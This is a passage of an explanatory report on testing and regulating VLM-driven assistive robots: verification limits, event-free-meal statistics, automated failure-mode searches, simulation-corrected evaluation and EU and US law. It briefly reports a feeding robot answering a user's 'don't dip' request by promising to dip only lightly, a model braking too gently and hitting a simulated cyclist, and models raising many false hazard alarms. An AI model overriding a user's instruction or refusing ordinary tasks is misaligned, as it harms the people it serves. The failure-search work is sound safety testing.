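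At a fixed setting, the wearable system's decisions to move or stop matched participants' own decisions, made with a button, 67% of the time. People accept a range of timings, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that a bite came at a bad moment. Preferences also differ. The two disabled users who tried the system at home chose opposite ends of its scale for how readily the arm advances. Their diagnoses and earlier use of FEAST suggest that they were Whitneck and Howe again, in which case the home evidence for both systems comes from the same two people.

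### What the checks have achieved on robots

*STeP* (2026) combines a VLM with signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that handles measured quantities such as distance. Its developers added requirements about place and order to LIBERO, the simulated tasks also used to show that VLAs are sensitive to camera changes. An attempt counted as a safe success only if the arm completed the task and met every added requirement.

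| System | Safe success | Broke at least one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| STeP | 80% | 20% |
| Similar VLM-based planner without the logic | 20% | 55% |
| SmolVLA | 14% | 53% |

The comparison with the similar planner is good evidence that the logic helped, at least in simulation. STeP's two percentages add up to 100%, so almost every attempt that met the requirements also completed the task. But one attempt in five still broke a requirement. The score alone doesn't show whether these failures came from the formula, the robot's estimate of the scene or the movement.

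Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, use rules about probability. When force sensors detect a snagged sleeve, their robot asks the user for help, changes its path or stops. A second layer of software represents the dressing task as ten states and estimates how likely the robot is to move from one to another. One requirement is

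P<0.1 [F abort]

which means that the probability of eventually abandoning the task must stay below 10%. F means "at some point".

The software updates its estimates as it runs by combining the original estimate with recent observations, giving newer ones more weight. If the original estimated probability of a snag is 10%, the weighted rate in recent observations is 40%, and the two count equally, the new estimate is 25%. When a risk passes its limit, the robot moves more gently or stops. The researchers tested the force responses in physical trials with simulated snags, but they evaluated the probability layer with calculations and simulation. This layer can respond to a pattern of snags before the next one, but only if the sensors detected the earlier ones.

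### Why nobody can yet verify the whole VLM

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a common method called model checking, in which an engineer represents the system as a finite set of states and a program checks them against a temporal-logic rule. This can work for a short program that has a robot offer a bite of food. A neural network also follows exact instructions, so a proof is possible in principle, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a useful method must handle networks that can have millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

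Testing every input is impossible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token requests, which would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years to test at a billion a second. If a request includes a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible images alone has more than 362,000 digits.

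Verification tools can check many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a tiny network scores readiness as max(0, 2a − b), where a measures how open the mouth is and b measures how far the head has turned. A score above 0.4 means "ready". If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must be between 0.5 and 1.1, so this one calculation proves that the network outputs "ready" for every combination in those ranges.

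In larger networks, the calculated ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − x is always zero, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. More exact methods avoid them but can take too long. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), verifiers time out or become far too imprecise beyond roughly 10 million parameters. Even a small VLM with 2 billion parameters is about 200 times that size.

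An assistive robot can still contain small networks that engineers could verify, such as one that turns a few head measurements into a signal to move or stop. They might prove that this network never allows movement when the measured head angle is beyond a limit, and that slightly brightening a particular test photograph can't change a small detector's answer. But neither proof shows that the head measurement was correct, or that the detector will recognise an open mouth in a new photograph. Nobody has an exact formula for which pixels make up an open mouth or a piece of chicken.

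Runtime assurance avoids the need to verify the large model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems that use such models as infeasible, and recommends restricting what the learned controller can do while the robot is running.

### Choking, allergens and other hazards without force

A soft fork can deliver a dangerous bite without exceeding any force limit. The participant with a tracheostomy tube needs to eat slowly, but FEAST's general ranges include high speed and a wait of only five seconds before the next bite. A designer could set a narrower range for each user, perhaps with advice from a clinician. The size of the pieces also matters, and because FEAST can cut only soft food, a caregiver has to cut anything hard.

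A rule that makes the robot wait for the user to swallow before offering another bite could reduce the risk of choking, but the robot would have to detect swallowing reliably. The throat microphone in *WAFFLE* picks up vibrations from swallowing, but the researchers trained their model to predict the time until the next bite, not to confirm that the mouth is empty.

Allergens cause a similar problem. A program can forbid the robot to serve any food that the vision model labels as containing peanuts, but the label may be wrong. FEAST's food detector often mislabelled items on mixed plates and needed descriptions such as "yellow potato wedge piece". A camera also can't show whether a brown sauce contains peanuts. When Howe told FEAST not to dip his apple in ketchup, it replied that it would dip apples only lightly, which might be acceptable for a preference but not for an allergy.

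*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) points out that temporal-logic methods require people to list every unsafe condition in advance. A designer who thought only about collisions might leave out hot soup, which can scald someone without pressing on them. A temperature sensor and a maximum serving temperature could help prevent scalds. Allergens are easier to control before the meal, when someone who knows the ingredients can keep them off the plate.

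## How much testing, and of what kind, would show that the robot is reliable?

Fixed rules can limit a fork's force and speed, but they can't determine whether a piece of food is chicken or whether a user is ready to eat. To estimate how often the robot gets such judgments wrong, its maker has to run it and count the failures. Rarer harms take more testing to measure, and showing that serious injuries are rare would take far more than the six to ten home meals in the feeding-robot studies.

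### Counting meals without an accident

Suppose a feeding robot has the same probability p of causing a harmful event at every meal, and the meals are independent. It will get through n meals without an event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, an event-free test supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

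| Claim, with 95% confidence | Event-free meals needed | Time for one robot at three meals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one event per 100 meals | 299 | 100 days |
| Fewer than one per 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.7 years |
| Fewer than one per 10,000 | 29,956 | 27 years |
| Fewer than one per 100,000 | 299,572 | 273 years |

For someone who eats every meal with the robot, one event per 1,000 meals is about one a year. That rate might be acceptable for dropping food in the person's lap, but not for stabbing them in the eye with a fork. A hundred robots could complete the longest test in under three years, but the maker would first have to justify putting them in a hundred homes.

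A fairly safe robot can also fail such a test. A robot with a true rate of one event per 2,000 meals, half the limit in the second row, would get through 2,995 meals without an event only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one event per 28,000 meals. A maker who expects an occasional event can plan a longer test that allows one event, which takes about 4,740 meals.

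The maker has to choose between these tests before starting, because extending the shorter test after an event raises the probability of passing for a robot at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Why bites by two people are not independent

Bites by the same person share a head position, a kitchen and a camera mounting, so the outcome of one bite helps to predict the outcome of the next. Suppose one person in ten leans in a way that makes the arm misjudge where their mouth is. A trial with two people has an 81% chance of including nobody like that, in which case no number of bites would reveal the problem. The formula used for meals also works for people, so a 95% chance of including at least one such person requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), rounded up to 29 participants.

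In FEAST's six home meals with two users, the robot delivered 70 of 76 bites. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 84% to 97%, or about 3 to 15 failed deliveries a day at 90 bites a day. This range is too narrow because it treats all 76 bites as independent, although three of the six failures happened in one meal.

Statisticians often approximate the lost information with

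effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With 38 bites each and ρ = 0.1, the 76 bites are worth about 16 independent ones. Fifteen successes in 16 would give an interval from 70% to almost 100%. The value of ρ is a guess, since two people are too few to estimate it.

Robot tests without users have the same problem. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested models on an arm that moves several items from one bin to another in each episode. Items in the same episode share a starting layout and lighting, so the analysis calculates uncertainty using whole episodes as the unit. Counting each item separately would have overstated the results' precision.

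### A guide robot that avoids 99% of obstacles

In September 2026, the Chinese company Yuanshan Zhixing Technology unveiled Xiaoyuan, a guide robot that rolls on flat ground and climbs stairs on legs. The company says the robot avoids at least 99% of obstacles indoors and 96% outdoors (Shen and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate*).

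Suppose a walk includes 50 obstacles and the outcomes are independent. At exactly those rates, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% indoors, and 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87% outdoors.

How worrying this is depends on what the company counted. Shen and Zhang don't define an obstacle, which could be a chair, a glass door, a kerb or a cyclist. They don't define success either, so the successes might include cases where the robot cleared a post but the person beside it walked into the post, or where a tug on the leash prevented a collision that the robot would have caused.

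The number of trials is missing too. If the robot avoided 99 of 100 obstacles, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 94.6% to almost 100%. If it avoided 990 of 1,000, the interval would run from 98.2% to 99.5%.

Failures may also cluster. A robot that failed only at glass doors would complete most walks without trouble, but it might lead someone into the same office door every morning. That person would learn more from a list of the robot's failures than from either percentage.

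The company says a district of Hangzhou has opened roads, shopping areas and parks for field tests, and that experiments are also taking place in subway stations and malls. Results from these tests would be much stronger evidence if they included the number of walks, the number of blind users and a description of every failure.

### Starting from the possible harms

Testing the robot on ordinary meals is the right way to estimate how often it causes harm, but a slow way to discover dangers. If a user orders hot soup once a month, a one-week trial probably won't include it. A tester who suspects that soup is dangerous can serve it fifty times in a week. The failure rate in those fifty servings won't apply to meals in general, so a maker needs both targeted tests and ordinary meals.

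Hazard analysis helps to choose the targeted tests. Analysts list the possible harms, such as burns and choking, and work backwards to the behaviour that could cause them. In one common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they take each command in turn and consider what happens if it is missing, inappropriate, badly timed, or too short or too long. For the command "move the fork to the mouth", the analysis might start like this:

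| Fault | Possible harm | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| No command when the user is ready | The user goes hungry | Open a dummy's mouth under a dim lamp |
| A command when the food is unsuitable | An allergic reaction | Put two foods that look alike on the plate |
| A command at the wrong moment | The fork arrives during a cough | Turn or jerk a dummy head as the fork approaches |
| A movement that stops too early or continues too long | The fork stays between the teeth or keeps pushing | Block the fork in a mouth-shaped force gauge |

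None of these tests puts a person at risk, but the list will be incomplete if only engineers write it. Nanavati and colleagues wrote theirs with a disabled co-author. A caregiver might add problems with washing the fork or moving the wheelchair.

### Changing one condition at a time

To find out why a robot fails, testers can change one condition and keep everything else fixed. Camera position matters a great deal, as the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests suggested. On the real arm in *PhAIL*, moving the camera and a bin from the same side to opposite sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between that model and the one that scored closest to it. A maker who moved the camera slightly between testing the old software and the new could easily credit the software with a change that the camera caused.

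Some failures occur only when two conditions are combined, such as a dim lamp and a shiny plate. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because six conditions with three settings each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. About a dozen carefully chosen runs can include every pair of settings, which makes them a useful first search. However, they may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, and a single run per combination can't measure a failure rate.

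### Tests that don't need the right answer

Somebody has to decide whether the robot behaved correctly in each test, which software engineers call the test oracle problem. People are slow at this, and VLMs are unreliable. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) found that when two VLMs judged 1,032 simulated robot videos, their uncertainty was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right.

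Metamorphic testing can find some errors without the tester knowing the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the right answer, then compares the model's answers to the original and changed inputs. If the answers differ in meaning, at least one is wrong.

| Change to the input | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Turn the plate by 90 degrees | The list of foods |
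| Dim the lamp slightly | The list of foods and the chosen skill |
| Replace "some chicken" with "a bit of the chicken" | The food that the arm picks up |
| Add the user's diagnosis to the prompt | The description of the room |

If a tester changes each of 100 photographs in five ways, a program can make 500 comparisons without any labels. The tester can also use changes that alter the right answer in a known way, as Li and colleagues did when they mirrored their pictures of two chairs.

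The method can't detect an error that stays the same. A model that calls every food chicken would pass the first three tests in the table. A large change to a picture can also change the correct answer. For example, a model should stop naming the foods if the picture is almost black. Testers therefore still need some photographs with known answers, including pairs of similar foods.

### Searching for failures automatically

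People tend to test for the dangers they have already thought of. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for weaknesses with reinforcement learning because finding them by hand takes a lot of work. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, May 2026) searches for combinations of conditions that a developer can understand, such as a nearby cyclist in the rain.

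They define a failure mode as a combination of conditions under which a model gives the wrong answer at least a chosen share of the time. Their software, Revelio, generates several pictures for each combination and counts the errors. Thirty possible conditions give about a billion combinations, so it can't try them all. It starts with single conditions, keeps some of the most promising and adds another condition to each. To avoid spending the whole search on near-copies of one failure, it scores each candidate as

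value = failure rate − λ × overlap

The overlap between two combinations is the number of conditions they share divided by the number that appear in either. For each combination, the formula uses the largest overlap with any combination already chosen in that round. The developer sets λ, the weight on variety.

For example, suppose the software has already chosen "dim lamp, steam, bowl" and λ is 0.5. "Dim lamp, steam, spoon" fails 80% of the time, but the two combinations share two of their four distinct conditions, so its value is 0.80 − (0.5 × 2/4) = 0.55. "Glare, tilted tray, fork" fails 60% of the time but shares no conditions with the first, so its value is 0.60 and the software chooses it next. A second stage is then trained on these results to predict which untested combinations are likely to fail.

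Chaudhary and colleagues tested models on driving and indoor robot tasks. With the same testing budget, Revelio found on average three to five times as many failure modes as random search. In one simulated drive, Gemini 3 Flash recommended gentle braking on the grounds that a cyclist was not close enough to require a stop, and the car hit the cyclist. In the indoor tasks, models missed hazards such as sharp objects and also raised many false alarms. False alarms matter in a kitchen too, because a robot that refuses to approach any knife can't help much with a meal.

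The search can combine only the conditions that people put on its list, and its generated pictures may differ from a real kitchen. It also tests so many combinations that some will look bad by chance. If a model's true failure rate is 20% on each of 1,000 combinations, and the search tests each one with ten pictures and reports those with at least five failures, it will make about 33 false discoveries. Testing each discovery again with new pictures would remove most of these. The number of discoveries also isn't an accident rate, because the software deliberately looks for conditions where the model fails.

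### Combining simulation with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their success rate may be wrong for the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct it. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in simulation and averages the differences. In its simplest form,

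estimate = average of the extra simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a feeding arm succeeds in 93% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. The team runs another 60 deliveries both in simulation, where the arm succeeds 57 times (95%), and on the real arm, which succeeds 51 times (85%). The real success rate is 10 points lower, so the team subtracts 10 points from 93% and estimates a real success rate of 83%. This is lower than the 85% measured on the real arm because the simulated success rate was higher for the 60 deliveries than for the 1,000, which suggests that the 60 were slightly easier than average.

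In the experiments, a laboratory arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With one model, real trials of 60 objects gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide, on a score from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real testing, by the team's measure. With a second model, π0, the saving was over 20%.

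The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which real trials will succeed. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first model and 0.59 for π0. When the researchers restricted the π0 test to three of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the extra simulations gave no benefit. A manufacturer can check this correlation with a small set of paired real and simulated trials before running thousands of simulations.

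The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated trials are independent draws from the same range of situations. This held only approximately in these experiments, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection of 3D models. It would be harder to satisfy for a feeding robot, because the simulator would have to reproduce events such as noodles slipping off a fork and people turning to cough. The method estimates average performance, and the reduction in testing may not carry over to rare injuries. Even if it did, cutting 2,995 test meals by a quarter would still leave about 2,250.

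### Lessons from large tests on real arms

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities tested seven VLAs on tasks they chose. An evaluator set up a scene, ran two models in turn without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. Software combined 612 of these comparisons into a ranking. As a check, the evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts.

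RoboArena's ranking from paired comparisons matched the full results better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its comparisons and the full results used the same tasks, while the conventional test used others. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a ranking based on a few tasks in one laboratory. But because the evaluators could change everything between comparisons, the results are poorly suited to showing the effect of one condition, such as the camera angle.

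A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. In September and October 2026, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues ran 5,699 similar comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, dormitories and food courts (*RoboColosseum*, 2026). They tested five VLAs and three general models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The general models were competitive with the VLAs, but no model completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening things. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% for the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% for those they rated hardest.

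Training for a particular task made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues trained the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot at the test site. The best model, π0.5, then succeeded in 84% of trials on one type of arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks. The models' ranking changed from robot to robot, and their ranking before the training was a poor guide to their ranking afterwards. A maker therefore has to test a model on its own robot and tasks, after any extra training.

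Averages over tasks can hide complete failures. In the same tests, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away in 88% of trials. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), π0.5 averaged 43.7% across tasks, with 90% for putting shoes on a rack and 0% for making a vegetarian sandwich. Even a perfect score over 25 trials leaves uncertainty, since its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 100%.

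A success rate also ignores speed, which matters to someone waiting for food. In *PhAIL*, a person steering the arm averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the two best models averaged about 77 seconds. These averages count an unrecoverable failure, such as an item lost outside the workspace, as 240 seconds. Which model came out best depended on the measure. GR00T completed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the best average speed relative to a person, and a third model, ACT, was the most likely to beat the person on a single item. A feeding-robot maker should choose the measure before seeing the results and ask users whether they would prefer faster feeding or fewer dropped bites.

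Most published tests are too small to show which of two models is more reliable. Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials, and that detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. In a survey of 13 papers on vision-language-action models, the papers usually reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals.

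Comparing models by all their completion times, instead of by a single pass rate, required fewer trials. This method could usually distinguish two of the three closest pairs of models with 25 to 30 episodes per model and object. It couldn't separate the closest pair, and a difference in completion times doesn't by itself establish which model is better. The most useful precaution in the study, which takes almost no extra effort, was to run the models in random order on the same equipment in the same session, without telling the operator which one was running.

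### From the laboratory to the home

None of these arms fed anyone. A maker would need to introduce the robot to people in stages, because each stage can reveal problems that the previous one can't.

| Stage | Who eats | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests with a dummy head | Nobody | Excessive force, a missed mouth, a stop button that fails |
| Laboratory meals | Staff, then disabled users | Bad timing, discomfort, confusing controls |
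| Home meals with a researcher in the room | Disabled users | Poor lighting, awkward furniture, damage in transport |
| Home meals with only the usual caregiver | Disabled users | Faults that the household can't resolve |
| Months of ordinary use | Disabled users | Rare events, wear, abandonment |

The maker should decide in advance which results would stop the trial and which would let it move to the next stage. If a researcher pulls the fork away just before it hits the user's eye, the maker should count that as a harmful event. Otherwise, the supervised meals will make the robot look safer than it would be with nobody there to step in.

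A home trial with 30 households, three meals a day and 34 days would cover 3,060 meals. If all of them passed without harm and the meals were independent, the maker could claim fewer than one harmful event per 1,000 meals. If instead the risk depended entirely on the household, with some users certain to have a harmful event and others certain not to, the same trial would show only that fewer than about 10% of households would have one in 34 days. The real situation is probably between these two cases, so for the same number of meals, adding households is better than adding weeks. Some households still need to continue for months, because a loose screw or a worn fork holder may take that long to cause a problem.

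### Disabled users and stand-ins

Researchers often test assistive robots with people who don't have the relevant disability. It makes sense for staff to check that the arm stops when it meets resistance, and to find crashes and loose cables, before asking disabled people to take part. But meals with these testers can't be added to the count of event-free meals for disabled users, because the testers can turn away from a badly aimed fork or push it aside, preventing the injury that the trial is supposed to measure.

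Stand-ins may also never make the movement that confuses the robot. FEAST mistook Aimee Whitneck's lean towards the straw for a nod, and a tester who sat upright wouldn't have triggered this mistake. Blindfolded testers are a poor substitute for blind users because they lack blind people's orientation skills. A language model that simulates the user, as GPT-4 did for the robot dog in Binghamton, has no body, so the test can't show whether a real user would bump into something.

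A trial needs to recruit people with different impairments rather than treat "disabled users" as one group. A trial of a feeding robot might need people with tremor, impaired speech, limited neck movement and difficulty swallowing, because each could cause a different failure. If the maker wants to sell the robot to people with dementia, the trial has to include them too, with proper consent and support. A small trial can't measure a separate accident rate for every group, but it can show which groups haven't been tested, so that the maker can limit its claims accordingly.

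Disabled people should also join the team that writes the hazard list and designs the tests, before the risky stages begin. Later trials should include people outside that team, unlike FEAST's home meals.

### When the model in the cloud changes

The SAVOR and FEAST arms both used OpenAI models that run on the company's servers. A provider can replace or withdraw such a model while the arm is still in use. Even a model that is better overall can introduce new errors, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the fire test.

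If the provider allows it, the maker can stay on a fixed version of the model until it has finished testing the new one. Storing the model on the robot gives the maker more control, but that model may be smaller and less accurate. Changes to the prompt, camera or image size can also alter the model's answers, so the maker should retest after those changes too.

A cheap first step is to give both models the same saved photographs and requests. Suppose the maker has 1,000, with these results:

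| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, although the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.057 in an exact test). The 40 new errors deserve more attention than overall accuracy. If one of them labels a peanut sauce as gravy, the maker shouldn't install the update, even if the new model is more accurate overall.

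Next, the new model can run in the background during real meals while the old one controls the arm. This shows where the two models disagree, given the current food and lighting. It can't show what would have happened if the arm had followed the new model's choices, so the maker still has to repeat some physical tests, starting with the dummy head.

When the VLM changes, how much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on what kept people safe. Measurements of a breakaway fork's breaking force still apply, because the new VLM doesn't affect the fork. Evidence that the robot rarely serves the wrong food depends directly on the VLM, so those tests have to start again from zero.

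If the provider changed the model every six months, one household would supply about 546 meals between updates. Reaching 2,995 event-free meals in that time would take six households, and reaching 299,572 would take about 550.

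## What do laws and safety standards require before such a robot is sold?

Assistive robots come under general product laws in the European Union and the United States, because neither has a separate law for them. Which laws apply depends mainly on the purpose that the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical file. The same robot arm can therefore come under different rules if one company sells it to feed people with paralysis and another sells it to load dishwashers.

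### How the stated purpose decides which law applies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, covers equipment that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as compensating for an injury or disability. A feeding arm for people with paralysis fits that description. US law similarly classifies a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or mitigate a disease or other condition, or to affect a function of the body.

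It is less clear whether a guide robot is a medical device. It probably is if the maker sells it to compensate for blindness, but it may not be if it is sold as a navigation aid for anybody. A disclaimer won't decide the question if the advertisements show blind people relying on the robot, because American and European regulators can take advertising into account.

The maker of a general-purpose home humanoid usually promises help with chores. A disabled buyer may depend on the robot for every meal, but that doesn't change the maker's stated purpose.

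| | Feeding arm for people with paralysis | Guide robot for blind people | General home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU law | Medical Device Regulation, probably in the lowest class | Medical Device Regulation if sold to compensate for blindness, otherwise machinery law | Machinery law, or possibly radio-equipment law |
| Main US agency | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA if sold for a medical purpose, otherwise the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
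| Outside review before sale | Probably none in the EU, uncertain in the US | Probably none in the EU, uncertain in the US | Usually none |

These are the likely results, and an authority could classify a particular robot differently.

### The feeding arm as a medical device in Europe

The Medical Device Regulation has four classes of increasing risk (I, IIa, IIb and III). Powered equipment goes into Class I unless a more specific rule applies, which is why powered wheelchairs are in Class I. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, so adding a VLM to a Class I arm doesn't by itself raise the arm's class.

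The maker of an ordinary Class I device checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to read the evidence before the first sale. The maker must still manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence, write technical documentation and report serious incidents. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

Under the regulation's general requirements, devices that contain software must be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with their intended use. A VLM can give different answers for the same plate, so a maker would have to remove the randomness or show that the variation does no harm.

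A new claim about what the robot does can change its regulatory class. Software intended to monitor physiological processes belongs at least in Class IIa. If a maker added a throat microphone and advertised that the arm waits until the user has swallowed, a notified body would probably have to assess the arm. An otherwise identical arm with no protection against choking could stay in Class I. The stricter treatment is justified because users will rely on the advertised feature, but it also gives makers a reason to leave the feature out.

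### The guide robot and the humanoid as machines

EU machinery law covers products with powered moving parts. Directive 2006/42/EC applies until the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks and declares compliance without a notified body. A medical robot must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

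The new regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after the sale, which would exclude a VLM with fixed parameters, or it might cover any behaviour that came from training.

If a humanoid uses a VLM to detect a child's fingers near its hand and stop, the broad reading requires a notified body to assess that function. If the VLM only chooses how to fold the laundry, and a simple force limit protects the child, neither reading requires that assessment. The law therefore gives makers a reason to keep safety functions out of the VLM, which is also good engineering.

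A self-evolving control system must also not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This requirement is easy to interpret for an arm that moves between a plate and a mouth, but much harder for a humanoid marketed as able to try whatever its owner asks.

### When the AI Act treats a robot as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6(1), AI in products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain listed EU laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body).

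*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the first condition. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance and does not affect safety is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its maker intended.

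| What the VLM does | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Stops the fork when the user turns away | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Lists the foods on the plate | Probably, if a wrong label could cause an allergic reaction |
| Tells a blind walker about stairs | Probably, because an omission could cause a fall |
| Suggests music during the meal | No |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the middle two answers. One of their examples is software that times the closing of lift doors. The software is a safety component because a fault could injure someone, even though its maker may intend only to run the lift efficiently. Under the guidelines, failures include wrong classifications, missed detections and delays, but not inconvenience. The guidelines were based on the definition that the Omnibus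 later amended, but the amendment kept the part about dangerous failures.

The second condition, third-party assessment, is harder for many assistive robots to meet. A Class I feeding arm doesn't need this assessment, so it isn't high-risk under this test, even if a VLM error could lead it to feed peanuts to someone with an allergy. "High-risk" is a legal category in the AI Act, so the lack of that label isn't evidence that a robot is safe.

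If the arm were in Class IIa, its maker would have to meet the high-risk requirements. These include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The data must suit the people the system is intended for. If the maker of a feeding arm tested it only with people who can lean towards a fork, it would struggle to show that its data covered users who can't.

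The Omnibus moved machinery law to a different part of the AI Act's list, so most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machines. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on these changes, the protection has been moved rather than dropped. The classification test still matters because the new machinery requirements will apply only to AI that meets it.

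A humanoid's maker might try to avoid machinery law by calling the robot a household appliance. Many appliances fall under electrical or radio-equipment law instead, and a humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The European Commission notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, even if they do not follow harmonised standards. The robot would then probably not meet the second condition of the high-risk test. It is unclear whether an authority would accept that a humanoid is an appliance like a washing machine.

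### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 | Applies |
| AI Act: telling users that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The older directive covers earlier products |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive still applies |
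| Cyber Resilience Act, in full | 11 December 2027 | Some reporting duties already apply |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for medical devices and other listed products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Equivalent AI requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 | The Commission has started work on them |

*Legal 500's* business summary of November 2026 points out that the new AI Act dates are fixed.

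The summary *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the dates don't depend on whether standards are ready.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the treatment of machinery a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not apply the emergency brake, leaving no record of why. A home robot could fail in the same way.

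The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation has some rules for self-evolving systems, including one on recording safety-related decisions, but it lacks the AI Act's detailed duties on data and quality management. Medical devices also have until August 2028, so the delay isn't unique to machinery. The greater risk is that the Commission's requirements for machines will be late or weaker than those they replace.

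### The American rules

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general controls, such as registration and honest labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, and the maker usually has to submit a 510(k), a file showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

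The closest category for a feeding arm is the "daily activity assist device" (21 CFR 890.5050), a modified adaptor or utensil that helps a patient with a task such as eating. A powered arm on a wheelchair could also fit the "wheelchair accessory" category (21 CFR 890.3910). A guide robot somewhat resembles an "electronic vision aid" (21 CFR 886.5900), which turns images of objects into sounds or touch signals. All three categories are Class I and normally exempt from the 510(k) process.

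A maker can't assume that the exemption covers a device that uses a VLM. A device can lose the exemption if it uses "a different fundamental scientific technology" from those already sold in its category. The FDA's example is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade. An arm that selects bites with a VLM arguably differs from an adapted spoon as much as a laser differs from a blade, although the FDA might instead compare it with switch-controlled feeding robots. A vision aid that physically leads its user raises the same question. The maker can ask the FDA for its view of the classification before committing to the product.

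If the FDA does review the robot, two guidance documents matter. A draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan for monitoring after the sale. The other, which the FDA finalised in December 2024, concerns predetermined change control plans. Such a plan lets the maker obtain permission for specified future changes in advance, and it has three parts:

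- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it
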